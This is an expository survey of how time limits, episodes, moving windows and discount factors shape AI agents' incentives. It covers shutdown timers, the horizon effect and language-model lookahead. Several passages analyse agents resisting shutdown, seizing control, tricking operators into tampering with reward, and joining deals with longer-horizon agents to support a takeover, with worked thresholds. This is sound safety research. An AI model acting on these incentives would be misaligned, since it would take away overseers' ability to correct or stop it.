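To build a timer, the designer uses R1 to reward the task and R2 to check, in a single step, whether the agent has shut down. R2 gives 0 if it has and a large penalty if it hasn't. Suppose the task lasts 600 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent's performance can then change its total task reward by at most 600. The designer sets the penalty at C times this amount, so C = 100 gives a penalty of 60,000.

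Now let p be the probability that the best policy has shut the agent down by the time of the check. The agent can earn at most 600 from the task, so the value of the best policy is at most

600 − 60,000 × (1 − p).

Assume that some other policy is certain to shut the agent down in time. Even if it does nothing useful, its value is at least 0. The best policy can't be worth less than this one, so

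600 − 60,000 × (1 − p) ≥ 0, which gives 1 − p ≤ 1/100.

The agent therefore stops with probability at least 99 percent. The same steps work for any task length and range of rewards, and give a probability of at least 1 − 1/C.

This is a worst case, and the agent will often be more reliable. An extra unit of reward offsets only a 1 in 60,000 increase in the chance of failing the check, so the agent will give up a step of work if doing so improves its chance of stopping by more than that.

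The derivation assumes that the agent knows what step it has reached and that shutdown can be made certain. If even the most reliable policy fails with probability ε, its value could be as low as −60,000ε, and the bound becomes 1 − p ≤ 1/100 + ε. A small risk of hardware failure therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly.

The same small risk can affect the agent's behaviour more. If ε is 1 in 1,000, removing the risk is worth 60 units of reward, a tenth of the whole task. The agent might then spend dozens of steps building backup devices to make sure it turns off, and the devices might outlast it. With C = 10, removing the risk is worth only 6 units, but the guarantee falls to 90 percent. So a designer who makes the penalty very large for safety gives the agent a stronger reason to take elaborate precautions.

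A timer also gives people much less control than an off switch. If each step lasts a second, the task takes ten minutes, and the agent still has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it earlier. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per second and can protect itself with a precaution that takes the first two minutes, during which it earns nothing. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of being shut down right away would otherwise be more than 20 percent.

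But the agent has no reason to interfere with the timer's switch from one reward function to the other, because the switch happens after step 600 whatever the agent does. If the switch depended on a person pressing a button, an agent that expected more reward from one function than the other would have a reason to cause or prevent the press.

The guarantee does not cover the state in which the agent leaves the world. A construction robot with such a timer could build a wall that stands until the check and falls down a minute later. The guarantee also applies only to an agent that maximises the combined reward, which a trained system may not do.

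### Repeated episodes as one discount matrix

Lattimore and Hutter point out that a fixed end date requires the designer to know the agent's lifetime in advance. Repeated episodes avoid this requirement because the agent can stay in service for years without looking beyond the current episode.

The agent's discount matrix fails the consistency theorem's condition at every episode boundary, where dates that had no weight get full weight. But the agent had no earlier preference about those dates, so its new plans don't conflict with anything it wanted before.

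Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm from inconsistency as regret, which is the value, under the time-1 weights, that the agent loses by following its later preferences instead of its best original plan. For repeated episodes, regret is zero in every environment because the agent still gets the best possible result in the first episode and, at time 1, gives no weight to later ones. It therefore wouldn't give up any reward in the first episode to control what it does in the second.

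The earlier self's actions can still harm the later one. Suppose an agent runs a workshop in episodes of 20 steps. At step 20, it can earn an extra 0.1 by leaving the furnace on, but this damages the furnace. Repairs then take up the first ten steps of the next episode, each of which would otherwise have earned 1.

At step 20, the agent leaves the furnace on because doing so gains it 0.1 units and it gives no weight to the later loss of 10. One step later, it would give up almost 10 units to prevent the damage, but by then it is too late. If every episode ends this way, the agent gains 10 units and loses 990 over 100 episodes. The agent never breaks a plan, though, because it intended from the first step of each episode to leave the furnace on.

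A designer who cares about the total could add a penalty of more than 0.1 for leaving the furnace on, but would have to foresee the damage and detect its cause before the episode ends. Longer episodes mean fewer boundaries between them, but they also give the agent more time in which it could benefit from gaining power.

Pardo and colleagues offer a different remedy for cases where time limits are meant only to give a learning agent varied practice. When the time runs out, the training program adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. With this change, the one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. The method works by making the agent care about what happens after the limit, so it doesn't help a designer who set the limit to prevent that.

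Designers sometimes want a system to have no concern for later episodes. A program that recommends articles influences what its readers will want to read tomorrow, and the designer may not want it to make their tastes easier to please. When a learning system changes its own future inputs in this way, the change is called *auto-induced distributional shift*. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) proposes keeping the incentive to cause such shifts hidden from the system, and provides tests of whether a given learning algorithm does so. These tests are necessary because training can reward effects across episodes even when the stated objective covers only one.

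### When an episode is really over

An episode limits an agent's ambitions only if nothing that happens after the episode can change the reward the agent earned in it. In the sealed-room design by Cohen and colleagues, the episode ends before the door opens. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the agent immediately receives zero reward for each remaining step. The agent may therefore have a reason to keep the operator in the room, but it gains nothing from power outside the room.

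Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn what its reward is, and two theories fit its experience equally well: the reward could be the number that the operator types in, or the number that the computer stores in its memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been equal. But an agent that believes the second theory might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the stored number.

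Their solution is to make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens within an episode. In some theories, the agent's actions change the outside world, which then changes the reward for the same episode. Such a theory needs memory to track the outside world as well as the room. Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate theory of this kind needs more memory than the true one. They then prove that, with a strong enough preference for small memory, the agent will almost certainly eventually rely only on harmless theories.

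The proof depends heavily on that assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. On a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, the better-performing programs for larger environments used more memory than those for smaller ones.

The design need not make the agent less capable within an episode. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. But no one could run the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

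Designers of practical systems can create the same gap by accident. *Scheming AIs* (2023) warns against editing the rewards for past episodes during training. A model trained this way might come to care that nobody ever edits the reward recorded for an episode. It would then have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, even though the episode lasted only minutes.

### Offers from agents with longer horizons

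A time limit restricts what the agent wants for itself, but other agents can still get it to serve their own long-term aims by offering it something in return. Suppose the robot with a ten-minute task is folding laundry, and an outsider offers help that would earn it 5 extra units of reward. In exchange, the robot must spend one step, losing 1 unit, to install a program that will gather money and computing power for the outsider over many years. The robot accepts because it gains 4 units overall and gives those years no weight.

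The robot would accept any payment above 1 unit, however much harm the program did later. A robot that cared about the distant future might have asked for more or refused. So the indifference that keeps a short-horizon agent from seeking lasting power also lets others hire it cheaply to help them seek that power.

One of the main arguments for short episodes assumes that an AI system would be rewarded for supporting a takeover only after the takeover succeeded. *Scheming AIs* considers a system that seeks reward only within its episode, and a takeover that would need about six months to succeed. On that assumption, the system has no incentive to support the takeover if its episode is shorter than six months. But its allies might be able to reward it in advance, and that possibility weakens the argument.

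The buyer doesn't need a long horizon either. Many short-horizon agents could together pursue a distant goal that none of them cares about, if their schedules overlap so that some are always starting as others finish. Each agent would do a little work towards the goal while it is new, and newer agents would reward it before its time runs out. They would do so because the agents who come after them would reward only those who rewarded their predecessors.

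Economists have studied such arrangements in firms and other organisations that outlast their members. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved that players with finite lives can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods of overlap are long enough. The result shows that such cooperation is possible, but doesn't imply that agents will reach it. It also doesn't cover a group of agents that all reset at once, since no generation then overlaps with the next.

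People who favour time limits can accept all this and still defend them. An agent with no time limit has reasons to acquire lasting power for almost any goal, even if nobody offers it anything. A time limit removes those reasons and adds no new ones. The laundry robot's motive to install the program comes from the outsider's offer and from a task reward that the outsider can increase. A designer could create a similar motive directly, for example by rewarding a short-horizon agent for imitating people who make long-term plans.

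The trade also depends on conditions that a designer can try to prevent. The outsider must be able to reach the robot and affect its reward before time runs out, and each side must have a reason to keep its word. If the outsider provides the reward first, the robot has no reason to install the program, since it would then lose 1 unit and gain nothing. If the robot installs the program first, the outsider has no reason to provide the reward. Providing the reward at the moment of installation solves this, as can a series of small exchanges, though the same problem returns at the last exchange.

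The sealed room prevents most such deals by keeping outsiders from influencing the reward until the episode is over, but the operator can still make them. For example, an operator who wants better cancer treatments can reward the agent immediately for proposing one, even though any benefit to patients would come long after the episode. The agent then works towards a long-term goal because someone with a longer horizon rewards it for doing so. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and that these will be correct only so far as the operator can tell.

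## A window that moves with the agent

An agent with a moving window never runs out of future to care about, as an agent with a fixed end date does, because a new date enters the window each time an old one drops out. Each new date can lead the agent to change its plans, and in the worst case this happens at every step and the agent never gets any reward.

### Always one step later

Lattimore and Hutter demonstrate the worst case with a small game. At each step the agent can either wait and receive nothing, or collect a reward, after which no more rewards are available. The reward at step k is worth k/(k+1), so it rises from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and keeps rising without ever reaching 1.

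Suppose H = 2, so the agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one.

- At step 1, it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2. It waits, planning to collect at step 2.
- At step 2, the 3/4 available at step 3 has entered the window. The agent prefers this to 2/3, so it waits again.
- At step 3, it can have 3/4 now or 4/5 at step 4, so it waits again.

The next reward is always larger than the current one, and the agent gives both the same weight. It therefore always plans to collect at the next step and, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, never earns anything. It knew all the rewards from the beginning, so its changes of plan don't come from new information. It wrongly assumes that it will carry out its plan, and an agent that could predict its later choices would do better.

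A longer window doesn't stop the agent from postponing. With H = 1,000, it plans at step 1 to collect at step 1,000, and at step 2 to collect at step 1,001. With H = 1, it takes the 1/2 immediately, because only the current step counts.

An exponential agent compares k/(k+1) now with γ·(k+1)/(k+2) for waiting one step. Waiting is better only if

γ > k(k+2)/(k+1)², which is the same as (k+1)² < 1/(1−γ).

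The left side of the second inequality grows without limit, so the agent eventually stops waiting. With γ = 0.9, the right side is 10. The left side is 4, 9 and 16 at steps 1, 2 and 3, so the agent waits twice and then collects 3/4, as it planned from the start.

| Agent | Collects at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving window, H = 1 | step 1 | 1/2 |
| Moving window, H = 2 or more | never | 0 |
| Episodes of two steps | step 2 | 2/3 |
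| Fixed end date, m = 10 | step 10 | 10/11 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | step 1 | 1/2 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | step 3 | 3/4 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | step 31 | 31/32 |

The agent with the moving window has a best plan at every step but abandons it one step later. An agent with no discounting and no end date would instead have no best plan, because collecting one step later would always be better.

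A program could fall into the same trap if it were rewarded for submitting a report and each extra minute of checking made the report slightly better. The trap arises only when the opportunity never runs out and there is no penalty for delay. If the opportunity ended after step 100, the agent would collect at step 100. With a penalty of 0.01 for each step of waiting, it would collect at step 9, because after that the reward rises by less than 0.01 a step.

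### Windows as a shortcut

Engineers often use moving windows, usually to simplify a calculation. They want a system to run well indefinitely but can't compute the best plan for an unlimited future, so they have the system plan a short way ahead and keep replanning. Such a system can make mistakes when judged by its long-term goal. If the window is itself the objective, the agent cares about nothing outside it and has no long-term goal to fall short of.

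In the collecting game, suppose an agent's real objective discounts rewards exponentially with γ = 0.9, but the agent saves effort by comparing only the current step with the next. It still multiplies the next reward by 0.9, so it collects at step 3, as it would after a full calculation. The agent that waits for ever does so because it gives both steps equal weight, not because it compares only two steps.

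Mattingley, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Receding Horizon Control*, describe the standard engineering method, also called model predictive control. The controller predicts costs and disturbances over a moving period and repeatedly solves for the best actions, subject to limits such as how far a valve can open. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2022) sets out the loop:

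1. Starting from the system's current state, find the best plan for the window.
2. Carry out the beginning of that plan.
3. Discard the rest and plan again from the new state.

Replanning lets the controller respond to a gust of wind or an error in its predictions. Engineers use the method in finance, hybrid vehicles and aerospace, among other fields. But Mattingley and colleagues note that a skilled designer can sometimes do as well by tuning a simpler, traditional controller.

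The method can fail badly if the window ends just before something important. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 for each step it works, and each step of work uses one of its battery's five charges. Recharging takes two steps, and a robot with no charge left can't reach the charger. If the robot plans two steps ahead and has one charge left, working earns 1 within the window and recharging earns nothing, so the robot works and is then stranded for good.

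Engineers have two common remedies. *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint* (Limon, Alamo and colleagues, 2006) describes combining them as the usual way to guarantee stability, which roughly means that the system settles where it should. The first is a terminal constraint, a condition that every plan must meet at the end of the window. If the robot's plans must end with at least one charge in the battery, it has to recharge. The second is a terminal cost, or a terminal value for an agent that collects rewards, which estimates how good or bad it is to end the window in a given state. If each charge left at the end counts for 0.3, recharging is worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and working is worth 1, so the robot recharges.

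The window could be as short as one step if the terminal cost equaled the exact cost of continuing optimally from the window's end. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018) explain in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* that the controller would then behave optimally. This follows from Bellman's recursion. The exact cost is usually too hard to find, so they study approximations and prove, for one class of systems, that the resulting error shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

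A longer window can therefore make up for a cruder terminal cost. *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) finds this trade-off in linear systems with random disturbances, where the controller's total cost comes exponentially close to the best possible over an unlimited future. According to *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, the faster an ideal controller could bring the running cost to zero, the shorter the window can be. Engineers often accept a rough terminal cost because terminal costs with the properties that standard stability proofs rely on are usually difficult to design, as *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs* (2024) notes.

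These remedies make it harder to limit an agent's concern for the future. The terminal value makes the robot look after its battery so that it can work long after the window ends. The robot still searches only two steps ahead, but it behaves like an agent with a much longer horizon. So a short search doesn't prove that an agent has short-term goals.

### The horizon effect in chess

Early chess programs searched a few moves ahead and then estimated the value of each position they reached, partly by counting pieces. Anything that both the search and the estimate missed had no effect on the program's choice of move. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the horizon effect.

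Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives an example in which White is bound to lose a bishop. In ChessBase's retelling, *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, the bishop is on a4 and Black's pawns are closing in. The program looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), then checks whether any captures would change the count of pieces.

If the bishop retreats immediately, Black advances a pawn to trap it, and after White's next move the program detects that Black can capture the bishop. The program therefore searches for a better line and finds that White can first push another pawn to attack a knight. Black takes this pawn, and then the bishop retreats. This uses up the three half-moves before Black can trap the bishop. No capture wins the bishop then, so the program counts the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost.

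One move later, the bishop is in as much danger as before. The program then considers giving up a rook for a bishop to gain another short delay. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

This resembles the collecting game, in which the agent puts off a gain because the next step always offers a larger one. In this case the program puts off a loss instead, and each delay leaves it worse off.

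Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early because a larger one is beyond its search depth. In one position, White has a pawn close to promotion, and advancing it immediately forces Black to give up a knight to stop it. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, it could promote the pawn to a queen without letting Black exchange the knight for it, but a program searching three half-moves ahead can't find this line.

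Programmers tried extending the most promising line by two half-moves to check that it still looked good. This exposes threats that take one move to carry out but misses longer ones, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon wasn't enough. He proposed that the final check should consider the same kinds of moves as the main search, so that it would detect an attack on a trapped piece as well as a capture. Alternatively, the program could store a description of each threat it found and check whether it was still there. Both proposals improve the estimate at the edge of the window, much as a better terminal cost does.

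Lattimore and Hutter remark that seriously inconsistent behaviour seems rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games reward delay as their example does. Berliner's cases are an exception, but his programs looked only about three to five half-moves ahead.

### Language models that look a few steps ahead

Language models can make similar mistakes when they choose actions one step at a time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove how much reward an agent can lose by looking only k steps ahead in a task of H steps. They construct a series of choices between a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for the first k steps. At step k+1, the good path gives the largest possible reward, R, and the decoy gives none. The agent then faces the next choice.

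An agent that looks k steps ahead sees two paths worth zero. In the construction it breaks ties with a rough score for how promising each action looks, and that score always favours the decoy. It therefore earns nothing, while the best policy earns R at every choice, so the loss is

R × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down.

In a task of 101 steps, an agent that looks 4 steps ahead loses 20R and one that looks 9 steps ahead loses 10R. Looking further ahead reduces the loss, but someone designing an environment to defeat the agent can always put the rewards one step beyond what it can see. The loss also depends on the misleading score, since an agent that broke ties by tossing a coin would lose only half as much on average.

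The agent in this construction never changes its plan. It is indifferent at each choice and gets what it expected within its window. If it cared only about the next k steps, it would have done nothing wrong, but it fails when judged by the whole task.

For their experiments, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts, from something named in the question to the answer. Each network contained at least one path to the answer, so failures came from the agent's choices and not from missing information. The researchers tested four models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in two agent frameworks, with four ways of choosing actions:

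- Single step takes the action with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the best scores so far.
- Lookahead simulates two steps before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates many paths up to three steps long, uses their results to revise its estimates of the first actions, takes one action and then plans again.

The first three results columns show the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over models and frameworks. The last two come from a separate analysis of the agents' choices. A trap is a first action that scores high immediately but makes the answer much harder or impossible to reach.

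| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than single step did, because it considers more paths but ranks them by the same immediate scores. Both methods' high trap rates are partly a result of the test's design, since the researchers picked traps for their high scores. A further test gives stronger evidence that the first choice matters. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the agents to start with a correct action, and all of them failed when the forced first action was a trap.

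Better planning could make up for a smaller model. When GPT-4o chose one step at a time, the smallest Llama model with FLARE beat it in five of the six combinations of framework and question set, and did slightly worse in the sixth.

The researchers also tested agents on simulated household tasks, using GPT-4o mini. A standard agent completed 61.3 percent of the tasks. A version that searched ahead and then committed to its whole plan completed 73.5 percent, and FLARE, which replans after every action, completed 77.8 percent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 percent with only partial lookahead, so training can apparently provide much of the benefit of explicit search.

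Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are predictable and clearly structured, and that their method needs some way to score possible futures. The experiments measure how well models plan for a goal that someone gave them. An agent that fails to foresee a distant consequence may still care about it, so these results don't show that language models have short-term goals.

### How much harm a cut-off can do

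Lattimore and Hutter's result that small inconsistencies do little harm comes with an explicit limit. Let Δ(k) be the distance between columns k and k+1 of the discount matrix, found by adding up the differences between their weights on all dates from k+1 onwards. Choose a small number ε, and let T be the first date from which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε under the time-1 weights. The agent's regret under the time-1 weights is then at most

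ε + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T−1).

To see why, let P(k) be the policy that copies the agent's actual behaviour before step k and then follows the best plan under column k. P(1) is the original plan. P(T) copies the agent until step T, so its value under the time-1 weights differs from that of the agent's actual behaviour by at most ε.

Let G(k) be how much better P(k) is than P(T) under column k. Judging the two policies by column k+1 instead changes this difference by at most Δ(k), because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under column k+1, P(k+1) is at least as good as P(k), because the two act the same at first and P(k+1) then follows the best plan for that column. So G(k) is at most Δ(k) + G(k+1). Since G(T) is zero, applying this inequality at each step up to T gives the bound.

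Suppose a program uses exponential weights γ^t but ignores everything beyond the next H steps to save time. When it moves from step k to step k+1, the only change is that date k+H enters the window with weight γ^(k+H). At time 1, dates after H have no weight, so ε can be zero and T is H+1. The regret is at most

γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … + γ^(2H), which is less than γ^(H+1)/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the bound is about 0.05, while an agent that got the full reward at every step would receive about 9. The 2011 version of the theorem has an extra term, the distance between columns 1 and T, which is as large as the rest of the bound. This doubles the bound to about 2γ^(H+1)/(1−γ), or 0.09.

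The larger figure is also useful because the regret above uses the shortened weights, while a designer may care about the full exponential sum. By that standard, ignoring the rewards beyond the window can increase the loss by up to another 0.05, so the total is still at most about 0.09, or 1 percent of the maximum. With H = 10, the regret could be as much as 2.0 out of a possible 5.9, so the window has to be long compared with the agent's effective horizon.

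Lattimore and Hutter also proved that an agent can lose almost as much as the bound allows. In their example, each self gives no weight to the current step and full weight to later steps up to a deadline. The agent can start a stream of rewards just below 1, and the rewards get slightly larger with each step it waits. At step 1 it plans to start the stream at step 2. At step 2 it gives the immediate reward no weight, so it waits for the slightly better stream, and it does the same at every later step. If the first stream would give 0.99 a step for ten steps, the agent loses 9.9, and the bound is 10.02.

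The theorem guarantees nothing when all dates in the window have equal weight. A new date then enters with full weight at every step, so each Δ(k) is 1 and the bound is H. H is also the most that the agent at time 1 could receive, so the theorem doesn't rule out a total loss, which is what happens in the collecting game.

### When the window is the objective

A designer might still choose a moving window as an agent's real objective, hoping that an agent that never looks more than an hour ahead won't seek lasting power. An agent with a window shorter than 1,000 minutes would indeed skip the one-minute precaution described earlier against a 1 in 1,000 risk of shutdown.

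With a longer window, an agent's age matters if its end date is fixed. An agent that starts with a fixed end date 2,000 minutes away chooses the protection if the risk arises in the first half of its life. In the second half, it declines because too little time remains for the protection to be worthwhile. An agent with a moving window of 2,000 minutes chooses the protection no matter when the risk arises.

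A short window may also not stop an agent from accumulating resources if investments pay off quickly enough. For example, a program might manage a fund and get a reward equal to the money it pays out at each step. The fund earns 1 unit per step at first, and every unit the program reinvests raises income at every later step by 0.2 units.

With a fixed end date ten steps away, the program reinvests everything for the first four steps, while more than five steps remain to recover the cost. At step 5, reinvesting and paying out are equally good, and after that it pays everything out. Its income has roughly doubled by the time it stops investing.

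With a moving window of ten steps, a unit reinvested now always returns 1.8 units over the nine later steps in the window, so the program reinvests everything at every step. At each step it plans to start paying out a few steps later, but it never does. Its income grows by 20 percent a step and after 50 steps is about 9,100 times its starting level.

The program therefore becomes very rich without giving any weight to what happens more than ten steps away. If each unit invested raised income by only 0.1 per step, it would return 0.9 units within the window, and the program would pay everything out from the start. So the window prevents only slow investments, and the program can keep making fast ones without limit.

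At every step, the program would also prefer its later selves to start paying out as planned, so it has a reason to change their goals if it can.

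## Exponential discounting as a soft limit

An agent that discounts exponentially weights future dates by their distance from the present, as an agent with a moving window does. But the passage of time alone doesn't change its plans, because each step forward in time multiplies its weights on all future dates by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged.

The agent will therefore keep the limit that γ sets on its concern for the future. But the discount weights never reach zero, so the limit's tightness depends on how large distant rewards can be.

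### A constant chance of ending

Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all, but a random process switches it off with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that it is still running n steps from now is γ^n, so a reward r then adds γ^n·r to its expected total. Adding up all the steps gives the exponentially discounted sum. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a philosophical justification for exponential weights, since the agent may die at any step and doesn't care what happens after its death.

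*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes how to convert any discounted problem in this way. The designer adds a final state that the agent can never leave, gives every other state a fixed chance of leading there, and scales down the other transition probabilities. With γ = 0.99, the chance of ending is 1 percent per step, and the agent runs for 100 steps on average, counting the current one. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) uses the same equivalence to convert a discount factor of 0.95 into a mean lifetime of 19 periods, not counting the first.

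The random process has no memory, which is another way to see why the agent's plans are stable. An agent that has survived 1,000 steps still expects 100 more, just as it did at the start, so surviving gives it no reason to plan differently. (An agent that is unsure of its chance of ending does learn from surviving, and its weights are then no longer exponential.)

An agent with γ = 0.99 in its objective and an agent that faces a real 1 percent chance of being switched off at each step behave alike only if they can't influence the random process. If they can, the second agent would gain by disabling the switch. The discounting agent has no switch to disable, because its "chance of ending" is only a way of describing its weights. A designer who wants a soft limit should therefore build it into the weights rather than shut the agent down at random.

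### How much weight lies far away

People often use 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the agent's discount weights, as a rough measure of its effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps. An undiscounted agent with 100 steps left before a fixed end date has the same total weight, but all of it lies within those 100 steps.

For the exponential agent, the weight on everything n or more steps away is

γ^n + γ^(n+1) + γ^(n+2) + … = γ^n/(1 − γ).

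With a discount factor of γ, the weights on all future steps sum to 1/(1 − γ), and the share of that total lying n or more steps away is γ^n. When γ = 0.99, about 37 percent of the weight lies 100 or more steps away, and a horizon must be 459 steps long to cover 99 percent of it.

| Steps away | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Reward there that matches 1 unit now | Weight with 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
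| 10 | 0.904 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 152 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 23,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000000019 | 540 million | 0 |

The weight on a payoff 1,000 steps away is tiny, but a payoff of 100,000 units at that distance is still worth 4.3 units now, so the agent would give up 4 units today to get it. The agent with the fixed end date would not give up anything for that payoff, however large it was.

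A designer can lower γ to make distant payoffs matter less, but this also reduces the agent's concern for the near future. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts the weight on a payoff 1,000 steps away to less than two billionths. It also cuts the weight on a payoff 50 steps away from 0.605 to 0.364, which could be a problem if the task takes 50 steps.

### Capped rewards and growing rewards

The limit becomes firmer if no single reward can exceed 1. All rewards from n steps away onwards are then worth at most γ^n/(1 − γ) in total. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses this bound in studying agents that can rewrite themselves. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.0043 at 1,000 steps and first falls below 1 at 459 steps. An agent would therefore never give up one unit of reward now for a project that yields no reward until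 459 steps later.

The cap helps less if the agent's usual rewards are far below it. Suppose an ordinary step earns a hundred-thousandth of the cap. A single full reward 1,000 steps away is then worth 4.3 ordinary steps, and a full reward at every step from then on is worth about 430. To keep the agent focused on its task, the designer should set the rewards for ordinary work close to the cap.

Without a cap, rewards can grow faster than the weights shrink. Suppose a sum of 1 grows by a fraction g at every step until the agent collects it. Collecting it after n steps is worth

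(γ·(1 + g))^n.

If γ·(1 + g) is below 1, the agent collects immediately. If it is above 1, waiting one more step always makes the plan more valuable, so there is no best plan. With γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1 percent a step is enough for this to happen.

The fund described earlier, which could grow by 20 percent a step, easily passes this threshold. A program with γ = 0.8 would pay out all its income from the start, because 0.8 × 1.2 is less than 1. A program with γ = 0.99 could improve on any plan to start paying out at a given step by reinvesting for one more step first. Its preferences are still consistent over time, since its later selves would agree that waiting is better.

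In practice, something eventually stops the growth. If the program can't reinvest after 50 steps, it has a best plan, which is to reinvest everything until then and pay out everything afterwards. Unlike the program with the moving window, it will carry out its plan, but it will be just as rich as that program by the time it starts paying out. Time consistency therefore doesn't prevent an agent from accumulating resources on the way to its goal.

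### The length of a step

The factor γ applies to each step, so the agent's horizon in clock time depends on how long a step lasts. If an agent with γ = 0.99 acts once a second, its horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps lasts 100 seconds. If faster hardware lets it act ten times a second with the same γ, the horizon falls to 10 seconds.

To keep the original horizon, the designer must replace γ with its tenth root, about 0.999. The chance-of-ending interpretation makes this conversion simple. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) writes γ = e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate, the rate at which the process ends per unit of time. For a step lasting Δ seconds, this becomes γ = e^(−λΔ). The designer can choose λ once, at about 0.01 per second in this example, and calculate γ for any step length.

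A faster agent with an unchanged γ isn't necessarily less ambitious. It still looks about 100 actions ahead, so it can write as much code or search as many files within its horizon as before. The only results it cares less about are those that take a fixed amount of clock time, such as a delivery that arrives tomorrow.

Discounting per step leaves a loophole when steps differ in length. Suppose a software agent treats each command as one step, but some commands take a millisecond and others start a job that runs for a week. Waiting for a week-long job multiplies the weight of later rewards by γ only once. With γ = 0.99, a hundred such jobs in a row would take almost two years, and a reward at the end would still have a weight of 0.37. The designer can close the loophole by discounting by clock time instead. A moving window counted in steps has the same problem.

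### How γ affects the motive to stay running

In the earlier example, the agent can remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of shutdown by giving up one step of reward. Its future, including the current step, is worth 1/(1 − γ) steps of reward, so the precaution is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.999.

A risk that recurs at every step gives the agent a stronger motive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns 1 unit a step and faces a probability p of being shut down at each step. If it cooperates, its effective discount factor is γ(1 − p). It can instead spend one step and an extra cost C on seizing control, after which nobody can shut it down. Seizing control is better if

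C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 units to seize control. With γ = 0.9 and p = 10 percent, it would give up at most 3.74, even though the risk is ten times greater. At γ = 0.5 or below, seizing control is never worthwhile, even when C is zero, because the step spent doing so is worth at least as much to the agent as its whole future afterwards.

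When C is zero, the condition simplifies to p > ((1 − γ)/γ)². An agent with γ = 0.99 gains by seizing control if the risk is more than about 1 in 9,800 per step. The threshold is squared because the agent faces the risk over roughly 100 steps, and each time it could lose roughly 100 steps' worth of reward. If the effective horizon is halved, the agent tolerates about four times as much risk before seizing control.

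Saklakov's assumption that the attempt always succeeds matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the attempt can fail, and that failure leads to immediate shutdown. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, the agent needs at least a 51 percent chance of success, even if the attempt has no extra cost. If p is 0.1 percent, it needs at least a 92 percent chance.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves a link between patience and resistance to shutdown without assuming exponential weights. In one example, an agent that tries to discover facts would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. It would also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. An agent that discounts exponentially has this preference whenever γ is above about 0.495, so even a very impatient agent can be willing to give something up to stay running.

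The theorem assumes that the agent can rank all its options consistently and that its ranking of any two doesn't depend on what else is available. It applies equally to agents that want to be shut down, which will make sacrifices to be shut down. Thornley considers training agents with discounted rewards a promising way to make them impatient. But an agent patient enough to be useful will give up something to influence the shutdown button, so people would have to ensure that influencing it always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

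*Revisiting the shutdown problem* responds to a related theorem of Thornley's with the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. Greater patience might not make such an agent resist the request.

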